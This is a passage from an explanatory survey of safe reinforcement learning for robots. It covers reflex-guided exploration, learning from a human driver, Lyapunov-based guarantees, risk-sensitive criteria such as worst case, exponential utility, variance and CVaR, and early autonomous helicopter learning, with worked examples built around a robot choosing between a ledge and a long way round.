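where D is the difference between its value and the highest one. Suppose "straight ahead" has a value of 3, "15 degrees right" has 2 and "15 degrees left" has 1. The weights of the two neighbours are 1/3 and 1/6, so the robot steers 15 × (1/3 − 1/6) = 2.5 degrees to the right. Since no weight can exceed one half, the robot never strays more than 7.5 degrees from the best command it knows. An epsilon-greedy robot could turn 30 degrees towards a wall at any moment.

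TESEO used the reflex method to learn the way from an office to a point in the corridor outside. After ten trips it reached the goal without colliding, and its path had shortened from about 13 metres to about 10. Millán also reported that the robot learned to avoid obstacles that its sensors could not detect, presumably after bumping into some of them. Reflexes alone cannot do this, because they react only to what the sensors detect.

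In the 2002 experiments, a robot had to follow a wall while staying 50 to 110 cm away from it. If it left this lane, it lost 3 points, stopped and moved back, and a reflex chose its next action. With reflexes alone, the robot left the lane about seven times in every 250 steps, and its path was inefficient. Learning made the path smoother, and none of the robots collided with anything at any stage. The lane helped by penalising the robot for coming within 50 cm of the wall, even if it didn't hit it. Most of these comparisons took place in a simulator because running them all on the real robot would have been impractical.

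In *Symbolic structures in numeric reinforcement for learning optimum robot trajectory*, Hailu (2001) used Millán's reflexes to restrict the actions of another real robot, which had to find its way from a room into a corridor. In an initial experiment, the robot could not learn the task from rewards and penalties alone. Given the reflexes and a rough division of its world into four regions, it learned the task in a handful of trials.

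Hailu's robot also learned from "virtual collisions". If an infrared sensor detected a strong reflection from something nearby, the robot received the same 3-point penalty as for a real collision and backed away. But the strength of the reflection varies greatly with an object's colour, so the robot could come much closer to a dark object than to a pale one before the penalty applied.

The main weakness of learning from reflexes is that the robot tries only actions close to its reflexes. Millán and colleagues acknowledged that this exploration may fail if the best action is far from the reflex. They said their real robot explored more actively for this reason, which gives up some of the protection. Later researchers have also used reflexes. In *Live reinforcement learning for mobile robots*, for instance, automatic reflexes return a robot to a safe state after an error so that it can train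 longer without supervision.

### Learning while someone else drives

A person can drive the robot through the whole task, whereas a reflex suggests only one action at a time. *Robot Navigation* (Millán, 2002) describes work from 1991 by Long-Ji Lin, in which a human teacher brought a robot to its goal several times along efficient paths. The robot learned Q-values from these trips, which gave it good guidance on where to search before it began choosing its own actions.

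In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots* (2002), William Smart and Leslie Pack Kaelbling divided this kind of training into two phases. In the first, a person with a joystick or a simple hand-written program drives the robot. The learning program has no control yet, but it receives the states, actions and rewards and uses them to update its Q-values. In the second, the learning program drives the robot and continues to learn. Smart and Kaelbling tested the method on a real robot that learned to follow corridors and avoid obstacles.

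Because Q-learning's updates don't depend on what the driver does next, the program can learn from a mediocre driver without copying the driver's habits. Direct imitation is more limited. Millán's chapter describes a neural network that Noel Sharkey trained in 1998 to copy a hand-written controller. The network outperformed the controller but inherited some of its limitations.

The first phase also helps the robot find its reward, because a driver can take it there on the first run. If the robot earns points only at the end of a corridor and starts out moving at random, it may take a very long time to earn any and may hit the walls many times.

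In the second phase, however, nothing prevents the learner from trying something dangerous that the driver never did. Suppose an operator always drives the ravine robot the long way round, so the estimate for the ledge stays at its initial value of 0. When the robot takes over, it prefers the long way. If it explores at random on 5% of its trips, and half of those random choices lead to the ledge, at first it falls about once in 800 trips. Initial estimates are often set high to encourage exploration. If the estimate for the ledge starts at 100, the robot heads there on its first trip without the operator. Researchers later used human demonstrations to teach helicopters to fly, a task in which a single bad choice could destroy the machine.

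### Lyapunov functions

None of these methods comes with a proof that a robot with realistic limits on its movement will stay safe while it learns. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtained such proofs with an idea that the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the late 19th century. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that keeps decreasing as the system runs. For a ball rolling across a rough floor, energy of motion is a Lyapunov function because friction keeps reducing it. The ball must therefore eventually stop, even if nobody can calculate where.

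Perkins and Barto applied this to a learning agent. Let T be the set of states that the agent should reach, let L be a function that is positive in every state outside T, and let Δ (delta) be a fixed positive number. Suppose that in every state s outside T, every available action leads either into T or to a state s′ for which:

L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ

The system then reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. For example, if L starts at 10 and every action lowers it by at least 0.5, the system reaches T within 20 steps. If it were still outside T after 20 steps, L would have fallen to 0 or below, but L is positive everywhere outside T.

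The same condition keeps the system away from danger. Until the system reaches T, L can never rise above its starting value, so the system can't enter any state outside T where L is higher. If the designer chooses L so that it is high in all dangerous states, a system that starts where L is low can't reach them.

The guarantee holds however the agent chooses among its actions, as long as it has only these actions to choose from. The agent can use any learning algorithm, explore at random or contain a programming error. This is useful because a learned policy can be hard to check afterwards. For systems with infinitely many states, no general procedure can decide whether a policy will stay within a given set of states. In 2000, Diana Gordon took another approach, which let the agent learn freely but checked each change to its policy before putting it into effect. Perkins and Barto noted that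 such checks work best when the number of states is finite.

Random disturbances make it unrealistic to require every action to lower L every time. Perkins and Barto therefore proved a weaker result for systems in which L has an upper limit. If every step has at least a fixed, positive chance of lowering L by Δ or taking the system into T, the system will eventually reach T with probability 1. There is no longer a fixed deadline for reaching T, but longer delays are increasingly unlikely.

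#### Swinging up a pendulum

Their first test was a simulated pendulum, a weight on a rigid rod with a motor at the pivot. The agent had to swing it from hanging straight down to upright as quickly as possible. The motor could produce only 22.5% of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, so the agent had to build up energy by swinging the pendulum back and forth.

In the units of the simulation, the pendulum's energy is:

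E = 1 + cos θ + ½ω²

where θ (theta) is its angle from upright and ω (omega) is its angular speed. The energy is 0 when the pendulum hangs still and 2 when it stands still at the top. Perkins and Barto used L = 2 − E as the Lyapunov function. At any moment the motor adds energy at a rate of torque × ω, so a push in the direction of motion always adds energy, and L falls. Once E reaches 2, the motor can switch off and the pendulum will coast to the top.

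The safe agent chose once a second between two controllers, both pushing in the direction of motion. One used the full torque most of the time and the other used half that torque. The energy could never go above 2, so neither could the speed. Without such a limit, some of the worst learners tended to spin the pendulum faster and faster, so the researchers had to cap its speed at 6 in the simulation.

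Other agents had different sets of controllers. Each agent went through 25 separate runs of 20,000 trials. After each trial, it took a test in which it did not explore. A test ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the top.

| Controllers the agent could choose from | Early tests that reached the top | Average time in late tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
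| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96.0% | 19.8 s | 900 s (stopped) |
| Constant torque in either direction | 82.4% | 19.5 s | 900 s (stopped) |
| Constant torque in either direction, plus one that balances the pendulum near the top | 50.4% | 18.7 s | 900 s (stopped) |

"Early" refers to the first ten tests in each run and "late" to the last 1,000. The first three agents switched to coasting when the energy reached 2. The fourth did not, so it relied least on prior knowledge.

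Only the agent with the full guarantee succeeded every time. The agent in the second row had the same two safe controllers, but it could also choose others, and in some tests it never reached the top.

The guarantee also made the safe agent slower, and its final policy took 12% longer than that of the least restricted agent. A pendulum moves slowly when it is about to change direction, and a slow pendulum gains little energy from a push. It is faster overall to push briefly against the motion, turn the pendulum around quickly and then add energy at a higher speed. The safe agent could not do this because pushing against the motion lowers the pendulum's energy, which it was not allowed to do.

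#### Moving a robot arm

Perkins and Barto also simulated a robot arm with three joints, which had to move to a stretched-out position. Movements were penalised according to how far the arm was from that position and how much torque it used. A standard controller could always bring the arm there while lowering a suitable Lyapunov function. Other controllers, such as one that first folded the arm to make it easier to swing, could save effort but sometimes made the function rise.

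To use these other controllers safely, the researchers let the arm follow the agent's chosen controller only while this made L fall fast enough. Otherwise, the arm followed the standard controller. Today this would be called a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

In tests during the first ten rounds of training, the agent with the rule had an average penalty of 445, compared with 2,219 for an agent without it, whose results varied enormously. The highest penalty in a single test was 2,412 with the rule and 244,510 without it, about 100 times as much. By the last 100 rounds, the agent without the rule did better, with an average penalty of 284 against 320. The researchers found the same pattern when they added random disturbances to the arm's movement.

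In the ravine example, a natural choice for L is the distance left to travel. Every step along the long way lowers L. Steps along the ledge usually do too, but a robot that has fallen off can't lower L any further. The ledge therefore violates even the weaker condition for random systems, so a designer who wants either guarantee has to remove the ledge from the robot's options, and the robot then goes the long way.

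### The cost of prior knowledge

The unrestricted learner ended up 6% better in the experiments on mixed controllers, and 11% better on both the pendulum and the undisturbed arm. The losses from restricting the learner were modest here, but they won't necessarily stay small, because they depend on how much better the excluded behaviour is, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

The pendulum and arm results also show that the unrestricted agents were ahead only in tests without exploration. While the agents still chose 10% of their actions at random, the restricted ones did better even at the end of training. The safe pendulum agent took 21.2 seconds on average, compared with 22.3 for the least restricted one, and the arm's average costs were 353 and 442 respectively. A random choice does less harm when all the options are reasonable, so a robot that has to keep learning throughout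 its working life might never benefit from the extra freedom.

Singh and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning is best used to improve partial solutions that people have already found through analysis or experience. This answers the objection that a designer who knows enough to build safe controllers hardly needs a robot that learns. The results support them, since their agent outperformed both of the controllers it started with. The safe pendulum agent also improved on the best simple strategy, cutting the time from 24.8 seconds to 21.0.

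The objection is harder to answer for the Lyapunov method. Perkins and Barto assumed they knew exactly how the pendulum and the arm would move. They acknowledged that with such knowledge an agent could do all its learning in simulation, where accidents don't matter. Learning on the real machine is most useful when nobody knows exactly how it behaves, but a Lyapunov function is then harder to find and verify.

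Even a small error in the model can remove the guarantee. The simulated pendulum had no friction. Suppose a real one loses energy to friction at a rate of 0.1 × ω². At a speed of 1.5, the half-torque controller adds energy at a rate of 0.17, but friction removes it at 0.23. The pendulum then loses energy overall, so L rises and the proof no longer applies.

Perkins and Barto suggested using Lyapunov functions that work for a whole class of systems, such as all pendulums with weight and friction in a certain range. The agent could then safely learn the details of the particular machine it was controlling. They expected this to work but had not yet shown it. Later researchers had programs learn Lyapunov functions, and the related barrier functions, from data.

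## 1994 to 2005: replacing average reward with measures of risk

The robot at the ravine takes the ledge because its goal is the highest average return, and that average can be 95 even if one run in twenty wrecks the robot. A penalty for falling changes the returns being averaged. From 1994 on, several researchers instead replaced the average with a measure that also depends on how low the returns are in bad runs.

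Researchers in finance and operations research had already used measures of risk. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed judging investments by the variance of their returns as well as the average, and in 1972 Howard and Matheson applied an exponential measure of risk to Markov decision processes. Most work of this kind assumed the probabilities were known. A robot that learns by trial and error has to estimate risk from its own experience, which is much harder.

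### The worst outcome

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions. Heger's alternative was to judge each policy by the worst return it could possibly produce. García and Fernández reproduce an example with two policies:

| Policy | Average return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| First | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
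| Second | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

An agent that maximises average reward chooses the first policy, which scores one point higher on average but 266 points lower in its worst run. An agent that uses Heger's criterion chooses the second.

To learn such policies, Heger changed the Q-learning update. The new algorithm, Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), stores the worst result so far. In terms of rewards, the rule is:

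Q̂(s, a) ← min { Q̂(s, a), r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) }

The agent still assumes that it will choose its best action in the next state, but it expects each action to have its worst possible outcome. The rule has no learning rate because the agent no longer averages anything. Since the rule takes a minimum, an estimate can fall but never rise, so it must start at least as high as the true value. If the estimates for both routes at the ravine start at 0, they stay at 0 and the robot can't tell the routes apart.

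Suppose instead that both values start at 100. The first trip along the long way lowers its value to 80. The ledge's value stays at 100 until the first fall, which takes 20 crossings on average, and then drops to 0 for good. Q̂-learning then switches to the long way and never switches back, even if the "fall" was really a faulty sensor reading. Ordinary Q-learning switched only after two falls in a row, and it could later switch back.

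*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) showed that many theoretical results for ordinary reinforcement learning also hold for the worst-case criterion. But the criterion can lead to poor policies because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. It rules out the ledge whether the chance of a fall is 5% or one in a million. If a landslide could wreck the robot once in a million trips along the long way, both routes would have a worst case of 0, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

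Gaskett encountered this problem in 2003 with an agent on a cliff path where any step might go wrong. The agent learned to jump off the cliff at the start. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. If the worst case always includes a fall, the agent loses 100 points by jumping at once and 105 by walking five steps and then falling. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett concluded that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

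Gaskett proposed a compromise:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ { (1 − w) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) + w minₐ′ Q(s′, a′) } − Q(s, a) ]

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the degree of pessimism (Gaskett called it β). With w = 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. García and Fernández print the rule without the final − Q(s, a), but it needs that term to reduce to Q-learning when w = 0. For example, suppose the old estimate is 50, the reward is 10, γ is 0.9, and the best and worst actions in the next state are worth 60 and 20. Ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate up towards 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. With w = 0.5, the target is 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46, so the estimate goes down.

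The minimum in this rule covers the agent's own next actions, not the possible results of chance, so the rule guards against bad choices later on. If the robot makes only one decision at the ravine, it has no later choices, so the ledge is still worth 95 and the robot takes it. If the robot must also choose where to step once on the ledge, and could step off, the ledge's value drops to (1 − w) × 95. The robot then prefers the long way when w is above 0.16, as long as the long way offers no equally disastrous option. In Gaskett's tests, a w of 0.5 produced about as much pessimism as Q̂-learning, although the agent did sometimes reach its goal.

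Heger also suggested a milder criterion, which ignores the worst returns if their probability is below a chosen level. In the ravine example, the ledge is still worth 0 at a level of 1%, because a fall is more likely than that. At a level of 10%, the ledge is worth 100, because the criterion ignores the possibility of a fall.

### The worst model

A robot may also be unsure of the probabilities themselves. In that case the designer can draw up a set of plausible models, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest average return under whichever model is worst for it:

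maximise over π: min over p in P of E[G | π, p]

- π is the policy and G is its return.
- P is the set of plausible models, and p is one of them.
- E[G | π, p] is the average return of policy π if model p is correct.

This is much less pessimistic than planning for the worst outcome. If an inspection shows that the chance of a fall is between 2% and 10%, the ledge is still worth 90 in the worst model, so the robot takes it. If the range extends to 30%, the ledge is worth only 70 in the worst model, and the robot goes the long way. If the designer knows that the chance is exactly 5%, the set contains only one model, so the robot maximises the average reward.

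The result depends on which models the designer includes. Many researchers start from a best estimate and include everything within a certain distance of it. One measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a best estimate p and an alternative q of the chance of a fall, it is:

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

With p = 5% and q = 20%, D is about 0.14, so the robot takes the ledge if the designer's limit is below 0.14 and goes the long way if it is higher. *Robust Q-Learning for finite ambiguity sets* (2024) lists earlier Q-learning algorithms for sets of this kind and for those based on another measure, the Wasserstein distance. Its own algorithm handles a finite list of candidate models, such as three engineers' differing estimates.

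*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005) treats errors in the model as the work of an opponent. One agent controls the robot while a second disturbs it as harmfully as possible, and the first learns the best response. The designer doesn't have to list the possible errors, but must still choose how strong the disturbances may be. If the opponent could push the robot off any path, the robot would be as pessimistic as Gaskett's agent on the cliff.

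Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, used a set of models to deal with dangers that no designer had thought of. Their agent maximises its average reward in the worst of the models it considers, and a single parameter controls the size of the set. The agent can avoid the ledge before anyone has fallen off, because in one of its models the ledge is deadly. It is an idealised mathematical agent, not a program for a robot.

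### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson's measure takes every possible return into account but gives more weight to the bad ones:

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βG)]

The parameter β (beta) sets the agent's attitude to risk. A negative β makes the agent cautious, a positive β makes it seek risk, and as β approaches 0 the measure approaches the ordinary average. Publications differ on the sign convention, and García and Fernández's survey uses both, but here a negative β always means caution.

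With β = −0.03, the calculation for the ledge goes as follows:

1. Convert each return. A return of 100 becomes exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, and a return of 0 becomes exp(0) = 1. The bad result is now the large number.
2. Take the average: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.097.
3. Convert back: ln(0.097) / (−0.03) ≈ 77.7.

The ledge is equivalent to a guaranteed 77.7 points, so the robot takes the long way, which guarantees 80. With β = −0.01, the ledge is equivalent to 91.8 points and the robot takes it. The robot's choice changes at a β of about −0.0275. As β becomes more negative, the value of the ledge approaches its worst case, 0.

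Exponential utility is closely related to planning for the worst model. García and Fernández cite two papers from 2012, one by Osogami and one by Moldovan and Abbeel, that proved the two equivalent. For a cautious agent, U equals the lowest value, over all possible models, of:

average return under the model + D / |β|

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that model and the true one. For β = −0.03, the lowest value comes from a model in which the robot falls 51% of the time. Its average return is 48.6, and its distance from the truth adds 29.1, which makes 77.7 again. The agent behaves as if an opponent could make the ledge more dangerous but had to pay for every departure from the truth.

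Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch pointed out that learning with this measure is difficult. One problem is that the best policy changes with time if later rewards are discounted. After t steps, discounting multiplies all returns by γᵗ, which has the same effect as multiplying β by γᵗ. Suppose β is −0.03 and γ is 0.99. A robot that reaches the ravine at the start of its run goes the long way. If it arrives nine steps later, which is less than a second at ten steps a second, its effective β is only −0.0274 and it takes the ledge. The other problem was that no version of Q-learning could estimate exponential utility directly from experience. Borkar derived one in 2001 and 2002.

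### Variance

If β is close to 0, exponential utility is approximately:

U ≈ E[G] + (β/2) Var(G)

Var(G) is the variance, the average squared distance between the return and its mean. Many researchers use this simpler form directly and maximise E[G] − k Var(G), where the positive number k sets the penalty for variability.

The ledge has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 × 100² = 475, and the long way has none. The robot therefore goes the long way if 95 − 475k is less than 80, which means k is above about 0.032. This corresponds to a β of −0.063, but with the exact exponential formula the robot already switches to the long way at −0.0275. The approximation underestimates the danger because variance captures only part of the effect of a rare disaster.

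Penalizing variance also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes. Suppose the long way sometimes leads past a second delivery, making it worth 80 on 95% of trips and 180 on the other 5%. Its variance is also 475, and with k = 0.032 its score drops from 80 to 69.8. The robot would therefore prefer the long way without the chance of a second delivery, even though that delivery could only increase its reward.

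This criterion also has technical problems. Sato and colleagues published a learning algorithm for it in 2002, but they assumed that returns follow a bell curve, which is not true of the ledge, where returns are either 0 or 100. Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed in 2011 that maximising the mean minus the variance in a Markov decision process is NP-hard in general, so the calculation can become impractical for large problems.

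### Giving more weight to bad surprises

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, made Q-learning cautious without converting the returns. Let δ (delta) be the term in brackets in the ordinary Q-learning update, the newly calculated value minus the old estimate. It is positive when a step goes better than expected and negative when it goes worse. Their algorithm multiplies δ by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, then updates the estimate as usual. The parameter κ (kappa) lies between −1 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a negative δ moves the estimate three times as far as a positive δ of the same size.

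At the ravine, the estimate for the ledge settles where the good and bad surprises balance. If v is this value, then:

0.95 × (1 − κ) × (100 − v) = 0.05 × (1 + κ) × v

For κ = 0.5 the solution is v ≈ 86, so the robot still takes the ledge. For κ = 0.9 it is v = 50, so the robot goes the long way. The robot switches at κ ≈ 0.65, where it values the ledge as if the chance of a fall were 20%. A robot that maximises average reward would switch if the actual chance of a fall were 20%.

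Neuneier and Mihatsch proved that the estimates converge under the usual conditions, although more slowly as κ approaches 1 or −1. They also proved that the policy approaches the ordinary best policy as κ goes to 0 and the worst-case policy as κ goes to 1, so a designer can choose a policy between the two by setting κ.

They tested the algorithm on an artificial stock whose price moved between 1 and 2. The price tended to rise, but the higher it was, the more likely it was to crash. At each step the agent chose to hold either the stock or cash, and it paid a fee whenever it bought the stock. As κ increased, the agent bought in fewer situations. It bought in only five at κ = 0.9 and never bought at κ = 1, since the price could always fall. This matches their objection to Heger's criterion, which was that an investment manager following it would never invest.

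They then ran 10,000 simulations for each of three values of κ, starting from a situation where a crash was likely. The agents with κ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4 lost money less often than the one with κ = 0, and their gains were not significantly different. A variance penalty would have discouraged large gains as well as losses.

These cautious estimates are no longer averages. A robot trained with κ = 0.9 stores 50 in its table for a route worth 95 on average, and nobody can read the 95 off the table. García and Fernández consider this a general drawback of methods that distort the values.

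### Risk as the chance of an error state

All of these measures describe the return, so they reflect damage only if damage lowers the reward. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, treated damage separately from reward. Their example was a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's output, and they thought it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake.

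Their method starts from a list of error states, which end the run. The risk ρ (rho) of a policy is the probability that a run ends in one of them. The agent can learn ρ the same way it learns the return. It receives a signal of 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, and without discounting, the expected sum of this signal is the probability of an error. The designer sets a limit ω (omega) on ρ, and the agent looks for the highest return possible within that limit.

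To find such a policy, the agent keeps separate estimates of the return V and the risk ρ, and maximises:

ξV − ρ

The weight ξ (xi) starts at 0, so at first the agent minimises only risk. If even the safest policy it finds exceeds the limit ω, the task can't be done safely enough. Otherwise, the agent raises ξ in small steps, relearning each time, until the risk goes above ω.

At the ravine, the ledge scores 95ξ − 0.05 and the long way scores 80ξ, so the robot switches to the ledge when ξ exceeds 1/300. This threshold matches the break-even penalty of 300, because a weight of ξ has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. But the designer no longer has to know that number and can set a limit on risk instead. With a limit of 1%, the ledge is too risky and the robot keeps to the long way, while a limit of 10% lets it take the ledge.

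#### The grid and the tank

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried this on a grid of 36 squares. The 11 squares along the left and bottom edges were error states. One of the two goals was next to the error states, and the other was in the opposite corner. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction, and the limit on risk was 13%.

The policy with the highest return scored 0.46 on average, but its risk was above the limit from two squares. The policy with the lowest risk scored 0.442, only about 4% less, and stayed within the limit everywhere, partly by heading for the more distant of the two goals from some squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two, which also met the limit.

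The second task was more realistic. A tank with a random inflow feeds a distillation column, which works best if the tank's outflow stays at 0.8. The controller sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps and must keep the tank's level between 0.25 and 0.75. Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 by mostly analytical methods, which assumed that the tank followed linear equations and that the inflow followed a bell curve. The learning algorithm needed neither assumption. The table shows the squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower numbers are better.

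| Method | Limit on risk: 20% | Limit on risk: 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned controller that measures the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The learned controller in the second row did best, but it could react to the level in the tank, while Li and colleagues had calculated a fixed schedule in advance. The third row is therefore the fairer comparison. There, learning did better than their schedule with the looser limit and worse with the stricter one.

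Geibel and Wysotzki also ran Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on the tank. It learned to hold the outflow at exactly 0.8, whatever the value of κ. The return is then always 0, the best possible, with no variance. But this policy can still do damage, because average inflows take the level up to 0.74, and a run with slightly more water than usual breaks the limit.

A designer could fix this by subtracting points when the level leaves the permitted range, and variance and κ would then have an effect. Geibel and Wysotzki objected that a designer can tell how likely an error is from a limit on risk but not from a penalty. However, their algorithm searches only policies without deliberate random choices, so it would not find the plan of taking the ledge on one trip in five. It is also not guaranteed to find the best policy, and its estimates may oscillate in some problems. The more general approach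 of limiting expected damage came from research on constrained decision problems.

### Crashes as data

With Geibel and Wysotzki's method, as with a penalty, the robot learns about damage by causing it. García and Fernández object that the robot must repeatedly reach error states, such as helicopter crashes, before it can avoid them.

If the chance of a fall is 5% per crossing, about half of all robots that cross the ledge 13 times will never fall (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). If those robots' estimate of the risk started at 0, it will still be 0, and the ledge will appear to meet any limit on risk. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 crossings in a row without a fall. For a limit of 0.1%, the operator would need about 3,000.

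A cautious update rule does not protect the first robots either. With κ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first fall lowers the ledge's estimated value only from 100 to 81, so the replacement robot also takes the ledge.

These criteria therefore mainly improve the finished policy. Protecting a robot during learning requires information about danger from another source, such as a simulator or models that the designer supplies in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm can learn from either simulated or real runs.

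### The worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, avoids several of the problems with variance and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst runs, and the designer chooses what share of runs to include, such as the worst 10%.

For the ledge, half of the worst 10% of runs are falls, with a return of 0, and the other half are safe crossings, with a return of 100. The CVaR is therefore 50, and the robot goes the long way, as it would at any level below 25%. At a level of 5%, every run in the average is a fall and the CVaR is 0. At 100%, the CVaR is the ordinary average.

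CVaR differs from plain value at risk, which is the return at the boundary of the worst runs. Heger's milder criterion works much like value at risk. At a level of 10%, the ledge has a value at risk of 100, because the boundary lies among the safe crossings. If a falling robot also destroyed a house below and lost 1,000 points, the value at risk would still be 100, but the CVaR would drop from 50 to −450. CVaR also doesn't penalize good luck. At the same level, the long way has a CVaR of 80 with or without an occasional second delivery.

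Methods for learning CVaR policies took time to develop. García and Fernández mention a 2010 algorithm by Morimura and colleagues that had been shown to work only on a problem with 14 states. Such policies are hard to learn partly because the best action may depend on how the run has gone so far as well as on the current state. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) cites several newer methods that learn them without a model of the environment.

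### Risk-averse learning in 2025 and 2026

Su and colleagues themselves returned to exponential utility. They studied tasks that are certain to end eventually and in which later rewards count in full. Without discounting, a robot's caution no longer wears off as the run goes on, and a single policy can be the best at every step. Their version of Q-learning replaces the usual correction αδ with:

α [ 1 − exp(βδ) ]

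where β is again negative for a cautious agent and δ is calculated without a discount factor. With β = −0.03, a good surprise of 20 points gives 0.45 in the brackets and a bad surprise of 80 points gives −10. The second surprise is four times as large but moves the estimate 22 times as far. At the ravine, the estimate for the ledge settles at 77.7, which is exactly its exponential utility. Su and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to the correct values if these are finite, and confirmed it on small problems whose values fit in a table.

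The values are not always finite. Suppose a robot is stuck in mud, loses 1 point per step and has a 10% chance of getting free at each step. It loses 10 points on average. But with β = −0.11, its exponential utility is minus infinity, because as delays get longer, their weight grows faster than their probability shrinks. To detect this, the algorithm checks whether an error δ leaves a set range, and returns minus infinity if it does.

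Su and colleagues also give an algorithm for entropic value at risk (EVaR), which always stays finite. EVaR at a given level is the average return under the worst model whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one is at most −ln(level). The program calculates exponential utility for many values of β and combines the results. They describe EVaR as a close approximation to value at risk and CVaR. For a rare total loss like the one at the ravine, however, it is considerably more cautious:

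| Level | CVaR of the ledge | EVaR of the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 11 |
| 25% | 80 | 33 |
| 50% | 90 | 55 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 |

With the level set to 50%, the robot would take the ledge under CVaR but go the long way under EVaR.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies exponential utility to actor-critic methods, which have the same two parts as the pole-balancing program of 1983. Its analysis suggests that the resulting policies perform better when the environment differs from the one used in training, and it tests this in simulation.

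Borkar and two colleagues used the same mathematics to keep a system away from dangerous states. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, start from the chance d that the next state will be safe. Along a given path, the chance of staying safe for n steps is the product of these chances:

d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ = exp(ln d₁ + ln d₂ + … + ln dₙ)

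The right-hand side is the exponential of a sum, as in exponential utility. An algorithm for exponential utility can therefore maximise the chance of long-term survival if ln d is used in place of the reward. At the ravine, a robot that always takes the ledge has a 36% chance of surviving 20 trips, and one that always goes the long way has a 100% chance. A robot using this algorithm therefore goes the long way, however many points the ledge is worth.

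Their system has two controllers that learn at different speeds. The faster one learns emergency actions that keep the system in the safe states, assuming that the other controller does whatever is worst for safety. The slower one learns to do the task at the lowest average cost, and considers only behaviour that stays safe in the long run. The designer specifies which states are safe, but the system must learn which actions lead out of them. Lin and colleagues tested it on a grid and on a simulated car, where a step outside the safe states does no damage.

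## 2001 to 2015: helicopters, teachers and states of no return

A robot that learns with a penalty or a measure of risk usually still has to cause damage before it learns to avoid it. Researchers who wanted to teach helicopters to fly couldn't use this approach, because a crash would end the training. They started from recordings of human pilots instead. Other researchers gave the learner a trusted controller that could take over in unfamiliar situations, or a way to calculate, before it went anywhere new, whether it could get back.

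### Why helicopters became the test case

A wheeled robot can stop when something goes wrong, but a helicopter in the air has to keep adjusting its controls or it comes down. Even hovering is difficult, which *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Kim and colleagues, 2003) attributed to a series of side effects. As the main rotor turns, the body tends to turn the opposite way. A tail rotor prevents this by blowing air sideways, but that also pushes the helicopter sideways, so it has to tilt slightly to stay in place.

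The helicopter was a remote-controlled Yamaha R-50, about 3.6 metres long, that cost about $70,000. The controller received 12 numbers (position, orientation and how fast each was changing) and set four controls 50 times a second.

### Practising on a model

Practising in a simulator avoids real crashes, but few people could write accurate equations for a particular helicopter. Researchers therefore had programs learn the simulator from flight data. In *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*, Bagnell and Schneider (2001) used this approach to find a controller that kept a real helicopter hovering.

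A controller that does well in one model may depend on that model's mistakes. Bagnell and Schneider built on earlier work in which a program maximises the average reward over many plausible models. Suppose ten models fit the flight data equally well. An aggressive controller scores 100 in nine of them, but in the tenth it crashes and scores −1,000. A gentle controller scores 80 in all ten. A program that uses only one of the nine models will choose the aggressive controller, but over all ten that controller averages −10, compared with 80 for the gentle one. Averaging is less pessimistic than planning for the worst model, because an unlikely model has little weight.

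Ng and colleagues fitted their model to 339 seconds of flight by a human pilot and tested it on another 140 seconds. Like Schneider's cautious planner of 1996, it made predictions from similar moments in the data and estimated how uncertain they were. An earlier learned controller for the same helicopter had worked in simulation but not in the air. Because a crash would be dangerous and expensive, the team checked the model carefully before using it. One concern was that its errors might be correlated from one moment to the next, as in Schneider's planner. The team compared its predictions with recordings over various lengths of time and confirmed that the helicopter rarely left the predicted range.

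In a noisy simulator, one controller may do better than another only because it got better conditions. The team's learning algorithm, PEGASUS, avoids this by drawing all its random numbers in advance and testing every controller with the same ones. Each test consisted of 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds. When the team used new random numbers for every test, the program failed to learn any reasonable controller.

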